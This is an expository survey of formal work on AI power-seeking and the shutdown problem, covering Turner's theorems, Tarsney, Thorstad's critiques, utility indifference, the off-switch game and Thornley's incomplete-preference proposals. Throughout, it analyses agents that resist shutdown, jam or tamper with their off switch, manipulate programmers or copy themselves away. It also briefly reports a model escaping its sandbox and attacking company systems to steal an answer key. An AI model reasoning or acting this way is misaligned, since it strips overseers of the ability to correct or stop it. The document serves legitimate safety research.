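Mathematicians have tried to make the vague phrase "a wide range of goals" precise by counting goals. A small model illustrates most of the idea. Suppose an agent can bring about one of four final outcomes: shutting down, painting a fence, sorting a library or watering a garden. We know nothing about its goals, so we draw a reward for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent then picks the outcome with the highest reward.

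None of the four outcomes has an advantage, so each is best in a quarter of the draws. An outcome other than shutdown is therefore best in 3 of 4 draws. If there were 99 other outcomes instead of three, one of them would be best in 99 of 100 draws.

The agent in this model doesn't dislike shutdown in particular, since it also prefers something other than watering the garden in 3 of 4 draws. But shutdown differs from the three jobs because they all require the agent to keep running. An agent that wants to paint the fence and one that wants to sort the library therefore both have reason to avoid shutdown, even though their goals differ.

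The same result follows without any probabilities. A single set of rewards, such as 8 for shutdown and 5, 3 and 1 for the jobs, can be arranged in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to shutdown in six of them and to a job in the other 18, and the count is the same for any four different numbers.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; presented at a conference in 2021) builds its theorems on this symmetry. The full set of rearrangements of a reward function is its *orbit*. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements support it as contradict it. This definition gives "most goals" a precise meaning without assigning a probability to each goal.

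Their agents live in a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. A *policy* tells the agent what to do in each state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they ask how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many reward functions:

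POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the total reward an optimal policy collects starting from s. The agent multiplies each reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it has to wait. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction at the front turns the total into something like an average per step.

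Suppose the rewards in the four-outcome model are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A machine that has shut down collects the same reward R forever, which adds up to R/(1 − γ). The formula then reduces to R, which averages 1/2, so the machine's power is 1/2. A machine that is about to pick one of the three jobs and keep it can get the highest of three rewards, which averages 3/4, so its power is 3/4. With 99 jobs to choose from, its power would be 0.99.

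Turner and colleagues compare two actions, the first of which leaves an agent with all the options that the second does, apart from a relabelling of the states, and perhaps some extra ones. They prove that, under certain conditions, the first action is optimal for most reward functions and tends to lead to more power. The result holds for every discount rate, but few environments are regular enough for it to apply. Another result applies more widely, but only to agents that care solely about their average reward in the long run. For these agents, it is enough to compare the places where they could end up. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so if there are several other places to settle, under most reward functions it is optimal to settle in one of those. In Pac-Man, for instance, it is optimal under most reward functions to avoid immediate death, even though most of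 these functions have nothing to do with the game's score.

The definition of power does not guarantee that the best move is the one that leads to more power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The move towards more power is best for only a third of the goals drawn.

Turner and colleagues limit what they claim about real machines. Learned policies are rarely optimal, and most real tasks involve things the agent can't observe. Designers also try to choose good reward functions, so some rearrangements of a reward function are more likely than others. They conjecture that agents that care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power would mean taking it from someone else.

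### Agents that aren't perfect

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They ask instead whether changing the agent's settings can redirect it, a property they call *retargetability*. In the four-outcome model, the settings are the rewards. Whenever the rewards send the agent to shutdown, swapping shutdown's reward with that of the fence, the library or the garden makes the agent do that job instead. Each setting that leads to shutdown has three such counterparts that lead elsewhere, and no two settings share a counterpart, so at least three times as many settings lead away from shutdown as towards it.

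This argument depends only on the swaps. It applies to a learner that tries different actions and keeps the one that seems to give the most reward, an agent that picks an outcome at random, and even a dial with six positions, only one of which leads to shutdown. It doesn't apply to a chooser that picks the same outcome whatever its settings, which Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn".

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" predicts that AI systems will become more retargetable as they improve, meaning that changing their goals will more readily change what they do. It illustrates this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never finds its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards for the items in the game can make it go anywhere else. Go-Explore explores far better and can reach other rooms,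 so changing the rewards changes where it ends up. People want AI systems they can direct to many different tasks, so useful systems will tend to be retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli thought the agents of 2022 were safe only because they couldn't learn a sequence of actions complicated enough to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes. That is less reassuring now that a model like Qi and colleagues' reward-seeker can break out of its sandbox, even if it did so only to raise its score.

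### When training makes shutdown rewarding

All these counts assume that the rewards for every outcome, including shutdown, come from the same distribution, so shutdown is no more likely than any other outcome to have a high reward. Developers can try to change that by training an agent to value shutting down when asked. If the training works, the assumption of a single distribution no longer holds.

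The size of the effect depends on how the other rewards vary. If each outcome's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and training then adds 0.5 to the reward for shutdown, shutdown becomes the best of four outcomes in about 73% of draws, up from 25%. With 100 outcomes, it is the best in 51% of draws, up from 1%. A bonus of 1 makes shutdown the best every time, however many outcomes there are.

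Now suppose the rewards follow an exponential distribution with the same average, so that a few outcomes are far better than the rest. With 99 alternatives, the bonus of 0.5 raises shutdown's share only from 1% to just under 3%, because at least one alternative usually has a very high reward. To choose shutdown, an agent has to like it better than the best thing it could do by staying on, not just better than the typical alternative. A more capable agent can do more things, so it is more likely to have an option it prefers to shutdown.

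The theorems still hold for the trained agent. Most rearrangements of its reward function would make it avoid shutdown, but the developers chose this arrangement on purpose, so the number of others is weak evidence of what the agent will do. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, an agent may be retargetable among tasks but not on shutdown. If users can send it to the fence or the library but can't change its willingness to stop, the swaps that the proof needs aren't available. Turner and Tadepalli list decision-making that isn't retargetable among the cases where their results don't apply.

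Whether training can produce such an agent is a separate question, given failures like the coin-collecting agent's. An agent that shuts down on request in every training episode might value obedience itself or something that obedience happened to bring.

Turner now has reservations about how people apply his first theorem, which concerns optimal policies, to real AI systems, though these don't affect the proof. A footnote in the 2022 paper cites his essay on reward and notes that it is loose to treat a reward function as a description of a trained agent's goals, as the paper does. He has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about alignment. He considers the retargetability paper better for explaining the concern to other machine learning researchers, because it might at least apply to realistic agents and the way people train them.

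### Comparing kinds of power

Turner's theorems apply to reinforcement learning, where an agent adds up rewards over time. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out a more general version. His agent makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. It maximises expected utility, but we don't know its utility function. Tarsney calls it a random agent, and assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no pattern of preferences is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

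The agent can choose only between *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each outcome. In Tarsney's framework, a position gives more power if it makes a larger set of lotteries available. He distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. It is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, strict if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and absolute if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

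If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus a few more, convergence is strict. The agent may prefer one of the extra lotteries, and it can ignore them if it doesn't. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, convergence is absolute. The agent can then improve on any lottery it would have chosen from the smaller set by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It would therefore accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position.

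Tarsney uses this to derive several items on the older lists. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, in which the world carries on without it, and an agent that survives could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information can't shrink an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. The case for resources is looser, since it assumes that things like money help with every goal.

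Before these results, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow had already complained that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, then of course it is useful. Tarsney grants that the proofs are simple, but replies that they still show something about the risks an agent would run. The bigger difficulty is that real choices nearly always close off some options while opening others, so one position rarely offers everything another does.

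Tarsney proves that no definition of power can avoid this. His proof compares two options, illustrated here with four outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An easy-to-please agent assigns a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest. A hard-to-please agent assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest. The table shows the expected utility each agent can get from each option and, for comparison, from complete control over the outcome.

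| | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome | Complete control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one outcome it hates, while the other agent wants a better chance at the one outcome it loves. Neither option offers more power in a sense that would let us predict what an agent with unknown goals would choose. So any ranking of positions by power must either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict what agents with random goals do.

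Complete control is different because neither agent has a better option. Nobody will ever have complete control, but Tarsney points out that expected utility changes smoothly, so nearly complete control is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about an agent with a real chance of dominating everyone else than about one among rivals, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up other things it may want.

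Whether an agent would try to seize complete control depends on what it can expect otherwise. If failure would give it a utility of 0, the easy-to-please agent has nothing to gain by trying, because it already gets 1 by ruling out the outcome it hates. The hard-to-please agent gets 1/2 from its best ordinary option, so it would try if its chance of success were above one half. With 1,000 outcomes instead of four, Tarsney's formula for the boosted option gives the hard-to-please agent only 3/1,002, so it would try at any chance above about 0.3%. An agent whose goals people can satisfy by ordinary means is therefore much less dangerous than one that can expect almost nothing from those means.

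Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, or that aligning them will be hard. He also notes that one agent's power doesn't necessarily reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza together and each will gladly accept whatever anyone else suggests, each has complete control over the toppings. Agents have reason to compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

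### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad, a philosopher, has pressed the sceptical case longest. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, challenged the mathematical argument, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the informal argument as well. He separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help an agent achieve most goals. The second is that capable agents will probably seek power. The third, which is the only one that leads directly to the disaster people fear, is that they will seek so much power that succeeding would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

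The claim that power is useful has the strongest support. Tarsney's results support it wherever one position clearly offers more than another, and shutdown comes close to being such a case. But the means on Bostrom's list don't all have equal support. In "Instrumental Divergence", Gallow also considers agents with randomly chosen desires. He finds that rationality alone would bias them towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later, but he finds no similar bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list.

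Gallow also doubts that keeping options open would lead an agent to disempower people. As Thorstad reports the argument, disempowering people would leave the machine with fewer agents to deal with, so it would lose some of its options. An agent could also want to keep an option, such as painting a fence next week, without wanting to make it as secure as possible by building a wall around the fence.

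Nate Sharadin, another philosopher, questions an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that resources and survival "promote" an agent's goals. He argues that philosophers' existing accounts of promotion don't yield the frightening conclusion. His objection is stronger against arguments that rely only on the concept of a goal than against Tarsney's argument, in which agents consider a position better if it offers a lottery with higher expected utility.

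Thorstad argues that an agent won't necessarily seek power just because power would be useful to it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent can have several goals, and showing that power serves one of them doesn't show that the agent will sacrifice the others to get it. This seems right, so we can conclude only that a capable agent will seek power when power would help and nothing else the agent cares about gives it a strong enough reason not to.

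If a utility function already includes everything the agent cares about, fairness as much as money, then the result for random agents isn't informative about agents trained to care about fairness. Tarsney also leaves open the possibility that an agent might be averse to seeking power as such. He suggests that if we know nothing about the agent's preferences, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so the two cancel out. They may not cancel out once we know something about the agent's training.

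For the catastrophic claim, Thorstad begins with the argument that people will soon deploy misaligned agents and that misaligned agents would seek this much power. Misalignment alone isn't enough, because an agent that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned but gives little cause for worry. The argument works only if the agents care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something else so much that they would accept human disempowerment to get it.

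Thorstad thinks the usual examples fall far short of this. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system told to cure cancer quickly, which gives tumours to everyone alive so it can run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Another standard example is agents that collect keys instead of opening chests, but these are far simpler than language models, which can explain why that would be a mistake.

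However, his test measures understanding, not motivation. Qi and colleagues' model attacked companies' systems that it had described as real, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. Stealing an answer key is very different from disempowering humanity, so their experiment doesn't establish the catastrophic claim either. But it weakens the case for expecting a model to behave well because it gives good moral answers.

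Thorstad then argues that Turner's theorems can't fill the gap, because they are mostly about avoiding shutdown. They would explain why people couldn't simply turn off an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try in the first place. Power in Turner's sense is also compatible with kindness, since an agent that wants to save the whales would like to be in a good position to save them.

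One of his objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If 97 dreams replace shutdown in the four-outcome model and the three jobs remain, the best outcome is a dream in 97 of 100 draws. If the counting argument works, then, people can solve the problem by offering machines Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see 97 dreams as much the same thing as being off, the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would choose.

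A defender could answer that we should count only outcomes the agent regards as importantly different. That is a reasonable rule for building a model, but applying it requires knowing what the agent cares about, and counting was appealing because it seemed not to require this knowledge.

Thorstad also asks why the rearrangements should matter to an agent that has only one set of values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these numbers, 18 put a crime at the top, the same proportion as in the four-outcome model. But his upbringing didn't assign the numbers at random, so it doesn't follow that he was lucky to become someone who helps. Training doesn't assign a machine's values at random either, and he expects that even imperfect moral learning would be enough for a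 superintelligent machine to see that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

The objection to treating the count as a probability is sound. The optimism about moral learning needs separate evidence, because an agent can see that something is better without wanting it, and no one has shown that a machine's training works as well as a decent upbringing. The theorems, the informal argument and Thorstad's objections therefore leave open whether a wide range of capable agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power.

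The case for concern may not need a claim that strong. Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad takes as his model, says that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. A much smaller chance might be too, if a single success in gaining power were permanent. But someone who makes only this weaker claim can no longer get the probability from instrumental convergence. They have to estimate how often training produces an agent with large ambitions and little concern for people, and how likely such an agent would be to have an opportunity to gain power.

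## Why is it hard to build an agent that accepts correction?

An ambitious agent that cares little about people will do no harm if somebody turns it off in time. In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". This works for most machines because they can't interfere. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero has no information that people can shut it down and couldn't prevent it anyway, so people alone decide whether it stops.

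If an agent knows about the switch and can interfere with it, whether the agent stops also depends on what it wants, and most goals give it some reason to keep running. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the slightest hint of betrayal. To misbehave safely, the system has to gain control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong thought this would be only a slight extra difficulty for a superintelligent system. A software agent has other options, such as copying itself to a new server or making threats and promises.

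A switch therefore protects people only from agents that can't interfere with it or don't want to. Better security helps with the first condition, and researchers can test current systems, as *ShutdownMod* (2026) does by inserting shutdown requests into recorded runs of language-model agents. The theoretical work addresses the second condition by studying what an agent would have to want to leave the switch alone and still be useful.

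### What a shutdown button has to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its standard form. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures (or at least reports them), and keeps itself correctable as it changes and builds new agents. To make this manageable, they study a single button. The agent has a utility function for its normal work, which may contain mistakes, and the designers have a second function that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that:

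- the agent shuts down when someone presses the button;
- it has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it;
- it has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it;
- any agents it builds obey the button too;
- it otherwise does its normal work as well as it can.

The simplest combination gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down when its programmers press the button. Suppose a robot expects 10 from its normal work, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the button. If shutting down is worth 2, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If jamming the button reduces the robot's total by 1, jamming is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot jams it. If shutting down is worth 20, the robot has an incentive to get the button pressed and might frighten its programmers into pressing it. A reward of 10 removes both incentives, but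 only until the robot's prospects change. If it wins a lottery and now expects 50 from carrying on, it again has a reason to jam the button.

Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalized for jamming its shutdown button or deceiving people would still want to avoid shutdown, so it would look for methods that the definition of "deception" didn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They want an agent that never has an incentive to avoid shutdown.

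### Utility indifference

Armstrong proposed to keep adjusting the reward for shutdown so that the agent always expects the same reward whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues analyse a version of this idea.

1. For each action it is considering, the robot calculates the utility it would expect from its normal work if nobody then pressed the button. Say this is 10.
2. It calculates what it would expect from the shutdown function if somebody did press the button. Say this is 2.
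3. The combined utility function adds the difference, 8, to the robot's utility after a press. The robot now expects 10 either way.

If the robot's prospects improve to 50, the correction rises to 48, so winning the lottery no longer gives it a reason to jam the button. The robot still shuts down when the button is pressed, because the correction is the same whatever it does next and only the shutdown function affects that choice.

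Since the robot expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, the probability of a press drops out of its calculations. Soares and colleagues prove that before the robot sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that is certain nobody will. This makes the robot good at its normal work but also causes the method to fail.

One failure concerns the agents the robot builds. Suppose the robot is writing software for heavy machinery on a construction site, and leaving out the shutdown feature would save 1 unit of effort, raising the value of its normal work from 10 to 11. If the robot were then shut down, the bulldozers would carry on without it, so suppose the value of shutdown falls from 2 to −1,000. The correction, which makes up the difference, rises from 8 to 1,011, and the robot expects 11 whether or not it is shut down. It therefore leaves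 the feature out, and would do so however small the saving and however large the disaster. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) allows for such cases by separating an agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and its subagents have shut down.

The other failure is that the robot can still have reasons to tamper with the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it can expect 5 on average. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If nobody has pressed the button, the coin must have landed heads, so the calculation in step 1 gives 10. The robot therefore builds the arm and gets itself shut down half the time. By the same reasoning, it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button after heads. This is harmless with a coin, but an agent that couldn't reach its own button might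 commit itself to doing damage whenever it had bad luck, so that people would press the button.

Soares and colleagues thought that changing how the agent reasons about what would happen without a button press might stop the tampering. The agent's failure to pass its shutdown behavior on to agents it builds looked harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. Armstrong's version avoids that failure but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles.

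They also found it unclear what shutting down should mean for a capable agent. A robot halfway through constructing a building could endanger people if it let go of every machine at once, but dismantling everything first might take days. They concluded that nobody had solved even the problem of the shutdown button.

### The off-switch game

In these proposals, the agent's normal goal gives it no reason to accept shutdown, so the designers have to compensate it for being shut down. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues tried to give the agent its own reason to accept shutdown. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is, so it treats the human's decision to switch it off as evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

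The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or presses the off switch. Suppose the robot believes its action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0, and the human knows whether the action is good.

Suppose a robot's action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Waiting for a human who never errs has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm. The robot therefore gains 2 by leaving its off switch alone, but only because the human's decision depends on whether the action is good. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of whether the action was good, the expected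 value of waiting would be 0.5 × 7 = 3.5.

People do make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't show the toddler a big red off switch.

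They model people who err less often when more is at stake, which makes waiting more attractive. If the human blocks the good action 12% of the time but lets the harmful one through only 2% of the time, waiting is worth about 7.9. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extends the solution to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20, and only the probability of harm changes.

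| Chance of harm, according to the robot | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect human | Waiting pays if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | never |

A robot that is 99.9% sure its action is right gains only 0.02 by consulting a perfect human, and it waits for a human's decision only if that person errs less than about once in 500 decisions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result for a version where the human signals their preferences to the robot. If the human isn't fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

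Even a perfectly rational human may lack information. If the robot has seen a test result showing that an action is safe, and the human would block the action without seeing the result, the robot has a reason to act without asking. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), giving either the human or the robot more information can make the robot either more or less willing to wait for the human's decision.

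### Objections to relying on uncertainty

Ryan Carey objected in 2018 that the robot's incentive to obey depends on its designers giving it the right model of what people might want. Suppose a programming error removes the harmful possibility from the robot's beliefs. The robot then expects 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − e) from waiting, so any chance e of human error is a reason to disable the switch. If the human presses it anyway, the robot must conclude that the human is mistaken. But programming errors like this are one reason people want an off switch. Carey therefore wanted systems that obey under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, carefully checked part of the program works.

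Yudkowsky's objection is known as the problem of *fully updated deference*. Suppose a machine is uncertain about its true goal, and people tell it that it should let them shut it down because they know something about that goal that it doesn't. The machine may do better by learning what they know instead. Once it has learned everything it can from watching and questioning them, it no longer has a reason to defer, even if the goal it has inferred is not what they want.

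*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Its only uncertainty about their preferences is which colour they like best. Pointing out that it might have the colour wrong would hardly persuade it to shut down, because it could just ask them. In a similar example from Soares and colleagues in 2015, a machine built to maximise people's inner satisfaction would readily learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

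Defenders of Russell's approach reply that these machines have the wrong set of hypotheses. If a machine's hypotheses include the truth about what people want, and it interprets their behaviour correctly, then learning more should bring its goals closer to theirs, so that by the time it stops deferring, it no longer needs correction. They propose starting with a very broad range of hypotheses so that the machine never rules out the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the switch is still useful when the robot knows people's preferences, since a human may know a fact about the world that makes the robot's plan disastrous.

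The reply seems right about the source of the trouble, and it makes Yudkowsky's objection much like Carey's. But the machine must still consider the right hypotheses and know how human behaviour relates to human preferences, including how people err. The designers need the off switch more if they get this wrong, but then they may not have it. Uncertainty is still better than unjustified certainty, because it gives the machine a reason to listen while it is learning, when designers have a chance to find their mistakes.

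### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks which preferences would make an agent interfere with a shutdown button, without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. He first proves that, under certain conditions, an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. Most of these conditions are standard requirements of sensible choice. For example, the agent thinks at least one step ahead, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. A more questionable condition is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

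The second theorem shows how hard it is for a useful agent to have no preference about the button. Imagine an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. Suppose it is indifferent between 5 facts in a short run and 3 facts in a long one. It prefers 4 facts in a long run to 3, so it must also prefer 4 facts in a long run to 5 in a short one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and at most 6 can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30. Whenever the button determines which run in such a pair happens, the agent has a reason to tamper with the button.

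Thornley's third theorem also shows that the agent will sometimes accept a loss to do so. Suppose an agent would give up one fact today to get three more tomorrow, and would rather keep running without this trade than shut down tonight. Then it must also prefer making the trade to shutting down tonight, so it accepts a loss today to keep running. A more patient agent accepts greater losses, and patience helps make an agent useful.

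In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the theorems leave out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it found in the street, but drops it when he tells it to. An agent may likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. An urgent request is evidence that something terrible will happen if the agent continues. An agent that respects people's wishes also dislikes tampering with the button after they have asked, which violates the condition that it doesn't mind tampering in itself.

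Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering with the button. He doubts that designers could be confident the dislike was general and strong enough, because button manipulation is a complicated concept and engineers understand little of what goes on inside trained systems. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this dislike only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore a request to stop. His point is fair, since an agent can fall well short of perfect alignment without being that indifferent to people. But he relies on the agent treating the request as evidence that it should stop, as the off-switch game does, and this gives little protection against an agent that is confident the request is a mistake.

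Thorstad also criticises a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which extends Turner's swapping argument to trained agents. They assume that training determines an agent's rewards only in situations the agent has visited, and that all rewards consistent with training are equally likely. They then construct new situations in which most of those rewards would lead a patient agent to avoid shutdown.

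Thorstad replies, much as he did to Turner, that training doesn't leave an agent's values to chance. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because no albino snakes came up in training. But shutdown may come up much less often in training than theft, so agents may generalise less well to it.

### Incomplete preferences

The second theorem depends on *completeness*, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People often seem to violate this. Someone may be unable to choose between a career as a teacher and one as a carpenter, and still be unable to choose if the carpenter's salary rises by $100. An indifferent person would now choose carpentry. Thornley calls the first person's lack of preference a *preferential gap*.

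He proposes building agents with such gaps on purpose. Under the rule in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), an agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finder still prefers 5 facts to 4 when both runs are short or both are long, but has no preference in any of the 36 pairs that mix a short run with a long one. If it can simply choose how long to run, it picks a length at random and then does as well as it can in that time.

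In the real world, an agent can usually change only the probability of being shut down. Thornley shows that the rule, combined with other conditions, leads the agent to ignore that probability. The agent adds up the utility it expects for each possible length of time before shutdown, without weighting the lengths by how likely they are.

Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of a short run, in which it will find 5 facts, and a 50% chance of a long run, in which it will find 10. Jamming its shutdown button would raise the chance of a long run to 99%, but would take time, so the robot would find one fact fewer in either case. A robot that maximises the expected number of facts jams the button, because 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 9 = 8.95 is more than 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5. Thornley's agent adds up the facts from the two possible runs without weighting them by probability, so it leaves the button alone,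 because 4 + 9 = 13 is less than 5 + 10 = 15.

The rule favors leaving the button alone here because jamming it uses resources. If jamming used none, both sums would be 15 and the rule would give the robot no reason not to jam it. Thornley thinks tampering will usually take time or other resources. The proposal also aims for less than full corrigibility, which requires an agent to repair the button and to build only correctable agents.

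Whether training can produce such preferences is an empirical question. Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), began with simple agents that collect coins in a small grid, where pressing a button delays shutdown and so makes the run longer. Each agent goes through the same grid many times and gets less reward for a run length it has already chosen often. If there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one on its first attempt, the formula Cullen and colleagues use lowers the reward for choosing long again by about 5% and raises the reward for choosing short by about 5%. Since the agent can't remember its earlier attempts, its best policy is to choose at random.

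Cullen and colleagues trained more advanced learners on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Usefulness measures the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it chose, and neutrality measures how evenly it divides its choices between lengths. An even split between two lengths scores 1 on neutrality, and a 78–22 split scores about 0.75. Agents trained with two standard learning algorithms scored 0.74 and 0.75 on usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents with ordinary rewards, possibly because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about such grids scored 1.0 on usefulness and 0.96 on neutrality.

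A harder test let language models pay to influence when shutdown happened, which their training hadn't included. According to the team's online summary, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Paying had been each model's most likely choice on more than half of the prompts, and after training it almost never was. This is encouraging for a first attempt, but an agent with the intended preferences would never pay, so the training instilled them only in part. Also, none of these agents was capable of seriously resisting shutdown.

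Thorstad objects that the preferences would make an agent forgo gains even if training worked perfectly. In one of his examples, an agent has two steps to collect coins and can press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers, and still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but they define usefulness this way because an agent that always chose the longer run would be liable to resist shutdown.

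The coin example is the worst case because the agent controls exactly how long it runs. If every option leaves every run length possible, Thornley's agent doesn't have to choose at random. It still won't give anything up to keep running, even when everyone would benefit, and this unwillingness is also what makes it safe. Whether that safety is worth the lost benefit depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown.

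### Proofs and their assumptions

Other proposals change what the agent wants or add a protective layer. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer for arbitrarily advanced utility maximisers and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". The agent has an incentive to protect the key parts of the layer, but in a hostile universe something else may be strong enough to break it.

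Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest giving an agent the final goal of being shut down. The agent would do useful work because its makers would then turn it off, and if it ever escaped their control, it would shut itself down. This proposal deliberately drops the requirement that the agent shouldn't want anyone to press the shutdown button, so it revives the worry that the agent would frighten or manipulate people into pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson consider this objection less serious than it looks.

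*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single utility function with five, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects on the world, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. Confidence in a plan therefore doesn't give this agent a reason to override people, unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which stops waiting once it is confident.

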